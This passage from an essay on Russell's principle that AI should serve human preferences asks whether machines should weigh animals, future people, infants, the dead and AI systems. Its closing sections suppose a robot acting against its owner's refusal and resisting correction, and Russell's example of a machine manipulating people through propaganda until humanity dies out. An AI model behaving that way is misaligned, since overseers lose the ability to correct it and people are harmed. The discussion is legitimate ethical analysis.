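Suppose the cages also spread a disease that will later do people 30 units of harm, which short-sighted buyers ignore. A robot that plans ahead values the cages at 100 − 30 − 50 = 20, so it still uses them. If the disease did people more than 50 units of harm, the robot would open the cages, unless it could prevent that harm at a smaller loss. For example, a vaccine that used 5 units would leave the cages worth 45, and the hens would stay in them. Better foresight helps animals when their suffering also harms people, but it also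 helps the robot find ways to prevent the harm to people without reducing the animals' suffering.

People can also be short-sighted about their own values. If a visit to the farm would more than double the buyers' concern for the hens, a machine that accounted for this would open the cages. A machine would also give hens a lower weight if it studied shopping instead of votes. In 2008, when nearly all American eggs came from caged hens, about 63 percent of California voters supported a ban on keeping hens in cramped cages. This weakens Russell's argument that asking for more concern is hard to sustain, because people who voted for the ban and bought the eggs apparently wanted farms to treat hens better than their purchases required.

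Automation can also remove some of the protection that human feelings now give animals. Kant thought that cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls people's compassion for one another. His argument gives no reason to object to a farm run entirely by robots if nobody sees what happens there. Baum warns that such robots could make farms more violent by replacing farmhands, who may feel some empathy, with machines that reflect the callousness of management. Robots that also learned from the livestock might reduce the abuse, or might conclude that they should free the animals.

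### Would a human-only machine be like a men-only machine?

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* responds directly to Russell, but it mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. Moret imagines versions of it that consult only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the machine. After enough reflection, the men might decide to give women's interests equal weight, but women would face a serious risk because their interests would count only as much as the men cared about them. Animals face the same risk under the original proposal. Moret thinks their risk is larger because people tend to care less about beings that are unlike them, and cites factory farming as evidence.

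Russell's argument against making machines care more about animals than people do is weak, because it would also apply to women in an unequal society. Suppose the men in that society build a machine and care too little about women. It would be reasonable to ask them to make the machine care more about women than they do. Whether the same request is reasonable for animals depends on how much animals matter, and people's current level of concern does not settle that.

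Russell argues more strongly in the same note that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic for humans, because Antarctic krill outnumber people by 50,000 to 1 and bacteria outnumber them by a billion trillion to 1. But Singer has long argued for equal consideration of similar interests, not equal weight for every animal, and a krill may have few interests or none. If a krill counted for a millionth as much as a person, all krill together would count for 5 percent as much as humanity.

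But the result is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose designers think there is a 1 percent chance that a krill counts for a hundredth as much as a person, and a 99 percent chance that it counts for nothing. Its average weight is then 1/10,000 of a person's, and all krill together count five times as much as all of humanity. A machine that gives animals direct weight needs an estimate of what it is like to be each kind of animal, and nobody knows how to check such estimates.

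### People who do not exist yet

The word "human" in Russell's first principle does not exclude future people. He calls their possibly vast number perhaps the most important complication in treating everyone equally. A machine cannot observe them, though it can reasonably predict that they will want food and breathable air. Many of their other preferences will depend on what machines do in the meantime.

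Designers could instead rely on living people's concern for their descendants. Eckersley warns that assistance games may already do this by pooling the preferences of existing agents, and that the result could be a "dictatorship of the present". The protection of future people would then depend on how strongly the living discount the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which measured discount rates ranged from −6 percent a year, which makes later benefits more valuable than earlier ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits worthless.

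Suppose a machine advises the world whether to spend or save its natural resources. Spending gives each of 8 billion living people 5 more units of well-being, a total of 40 billion. In 200 years, 10 billion people will have 40 units each if the world spends and 80 if it saves, so spending leaves them with 400 billion fewer units in total. If living people discount the future by 1 percent a year, they value that loss at about 55 billion units, and the machine recommends saving. If they discount it by 3 percent, they value the loss at about 1 billion, and the machine recommends spending.

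The choice between spending resources and saving them also affects who will be born, which complicates giving future people standing of their own, even if that might seem fairer. Different policies lead people to move, work and meet differently, and so to have different children. After 200 years of spending, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the resources had been saved. If their lives are worth living, these people can't say that spending made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have been born. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine that looks for people whose preferences it has frustrated will not find any among them.

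Preferences, as Russell defines them, cover complete futures, so a living person can prefer a future in which whoever is alive in 200 years has a better life. The machine can act on that preference without identifying a particular person who would be harmed, but only if living people have it. If the machine instead counts the preferences of whoever will exist, it has a reason to bring about people who are easy to please, much as it may have a reason to change the preferences of someone already alive.

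Some choices affect whether there will be future people. In his interview with Carroll, Russell described a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide without killing anyone. It runs a decades-long social media campaign to convince people that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out. If only living people's preferences count, and the campaign has persuaded them, then nobody whose preferences count objects.

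### How many people should there be?

If a machine counts everyone who will ever live, it needs a way to compare populations of different sizes. Henry Sidgwick concluded in 1874 that the best size is the one that produces the largest total happiness. Suppose 10 billion people have a well-being of 100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. If 20 billion people had 90 each, the total would be 1.8 trillion, so a machine that maximizes the total would choose the larger population. It would also choose to double the population again if everyone's well-being fell by another tenth. After 44 such steps, each person's well-being is below 1, though the total has grown at every step. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better.

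Maximizing the average avoids this result but leads to a worse one. Suppose 1,000 people have a well-being of 100 each. Adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95. Adding ten people whose lives are torture, at −100 each, lowers it only to about 98. Given a choice between the two, a machine that maximizes the average would therefore create the ten tortured people.

Russell admits in *Human Compatible* that he has no solution. He suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for choosing between populations, like the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern found for one person's choices. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which Eckersley describes, suggests that the difficulty is not only a shortage of axioms. The proof compares four populations. With illustrative numbers, they are:

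| Population | Number of people | Well-being of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 1,000, plus 1 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| C | 1,001,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 | 3 |

B is at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, because it removes an enormous inequality and most people gain. The theorem assumes this only when the worse-off group is large enough. D is better than C because everyone has more. So D is better than A. But most people also think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. If A is such a population and the lives in D are barely worth living, D cannot be better than A. Adding axioms would not remove this contradiction.

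The problem could become practical soon. Russell expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some solutions would limit or reduce the population. But if larger populations are better and distant generations matter, he thinks people will need to work much harder on settling other planets. A machine that only advised could present the options and leave the choice to people, but one that acted would need an answer to the problem.

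### Infants, dementia and the dead

Babies have standing under the first principle, but they have no ranking of complete futures for a machine to learn. Crying shows that a baby is cold or hungry. For everything else, someone has to choose for the baby, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks excluding children might do little damage if their parents have standing, because parents usually care so much about them.

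That does not protect a child whose parents don't care. To protect that child, a machine has to count the child's warmth and safety for their own sake, which Russell's formulas allow because they include each person's intrinsic well-being. But a hen can be warm and safe too. If babies count because of how their lives go for them, and not because of what they prefer or who loves them, it is hard to see why hens should not count at all. Someone could answer that babies will grow up to have preferences, but this leaves out people with the most severe lifelong cognitive disabilities, whom machines should surely protect too. Limiting moral standing to humans includes them, but only by treating species itself as morally important, which Singer denies.

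People who develop dementia once had preferences, so a proxy can ask what they would have wanted. But in a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other proxies correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68 percent of the time. A machine with records of someone's whole life might do better.

Better prediction would not help when a patient's past and present wishes conflict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He asked what doctors should do if she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Dworkin thought they should follow the document, because she would have signed it when she could still judge her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the woman who is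 now enjoying her life has interests of her own, which an earlier decision should not override. Russell's definition of a preference favors following the document, since only the earlier Margo could rank complete futures. His rule that machines should serve people's current preferences favors treating her. When other people's preferences change, a machine can at least explain the conflict and ask again, but Margo can no longer understand the question.

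Some of the dead left clear instructions, as the widow did about her garden. Russell notes that the people of 2019 might want machines to keep respecting their preferences in 2099, when many of them will be dead. But about 100 billion people have died, more than ten for every person now alive, so if machines gave their wishes full weight, the living would lose most disputes. Many of the dead also wanted things that hardly anyone would now defend. The law has a reasonable compromise for property: it enforces wills but often limits how long the dead can control what they leave. Designers could set a similar limit, but they would have to choose its length.

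### AI systems as holders of interests

Some AI systems may eventually have interests that matter for their own sake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that people may one day need an ethical framework for sharing the world fairly with animals and digital minds. Baum discusses a proposal to give legal standing to AI systems that can interact in complex ways, are conscious of themselves and can pursue the good of a group. Baum's paper also includes the opposing view that nobody should build such systems.

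A simple sum of preferences would give AI systems a great deal of power, because someone could create a majority by making 10 billion copies of one system. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that people could already bias such a sum by changing who is in the population, through fertility policy or even genocide. Copying programs would be much faster. Yet Baum also says that denying AI systems a vote because they would win is comparable to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority.

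A machine built on Russell's principles would not need its own preferences counted, because its only objective is to satisfy people's preferences. Counting a machine's preferences could even be unfair to people other than its owner. If Harriet owned 100 robots that were completely loyal to her, counting their preferences as well as hers would count hers 101 times.

Even an AI system that wants only to serve might suffer while it does so. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that aligning an AI system could wrong it if the system has moral status. Designing systems to be more like human minds makes that more likely, but designing them to be less like human minds increases the risk of harming them in ways that people would not recognize. Under Russell's first principle, an AI system's suffering would count only if people cared about it.

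### The case for counting only humans

The best defense of Russell's limit is that it keeps control with people. In the off-switch game, a robot waits for permission because the person's refusal is evidence that the action is bad by the robot's own standard. Suppose the farm robot counts hens directly, at full weight, and opening the cages scores 900 by its standard. Its owner will refuse, because keeping the cages is worth 50 to people. The robot gets 900 by acting and nothing by asking, so it has no reason to ask. The hens benefit if the designers have given them the right weight, but if the designers have given krill the wrong weight, people will want to correct the robot and it will have a reason to stop them.

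A machine that counts only human preferences would learn from the owner's refusal. People could still become kinder and ban cages, and the machine would follow. On this view, persuading people to care about animals is safer than fixing the weights in advance.

Moret accepts that practical considerations like these might outweigh the case for including animals directly. In *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment*, Moret, Tse and colleagues (2026) explain that they had pragmatic reasons for asking for only "basic" alignment with animal welfare, and they agree that the right degree of alignment depends on what the system is for.

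Designers could also give animals moral standing while leaving control with the owner. A robot could consider hens' interests when deciding what to propose, but follow a fixed rule never to act against its owner's refusal. The owner would then have to consider the hens before refusing. Uncertainty about human preferences would not produce this rule, so designers would have to build it in and make sure it held. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training language models to show more compassion for animals did not harm their capabilities or conventional alignment, and that compassion for animals and for humans seemed to reinforce each other. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about how a powerful machine would act if its owner refused to let it free the hens.

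Waiting for people to care more about animals is also risky. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* argues that AI systems will probably take over decisions about farming and wild animals once they outperform people at every mental task. Shaping the values these systems learn before then may be the last chance to influence how future animals live. Russell could answer that his machines are meant to keep following human preferences as those preferences change, so people would never hand over the decision. But people's concern for animals depends partly on what they see. If shoppers would rather not know what happens on farms, a machine that serves that wish will keep it out of sight, and their concern for the animals is unlikely to grow.
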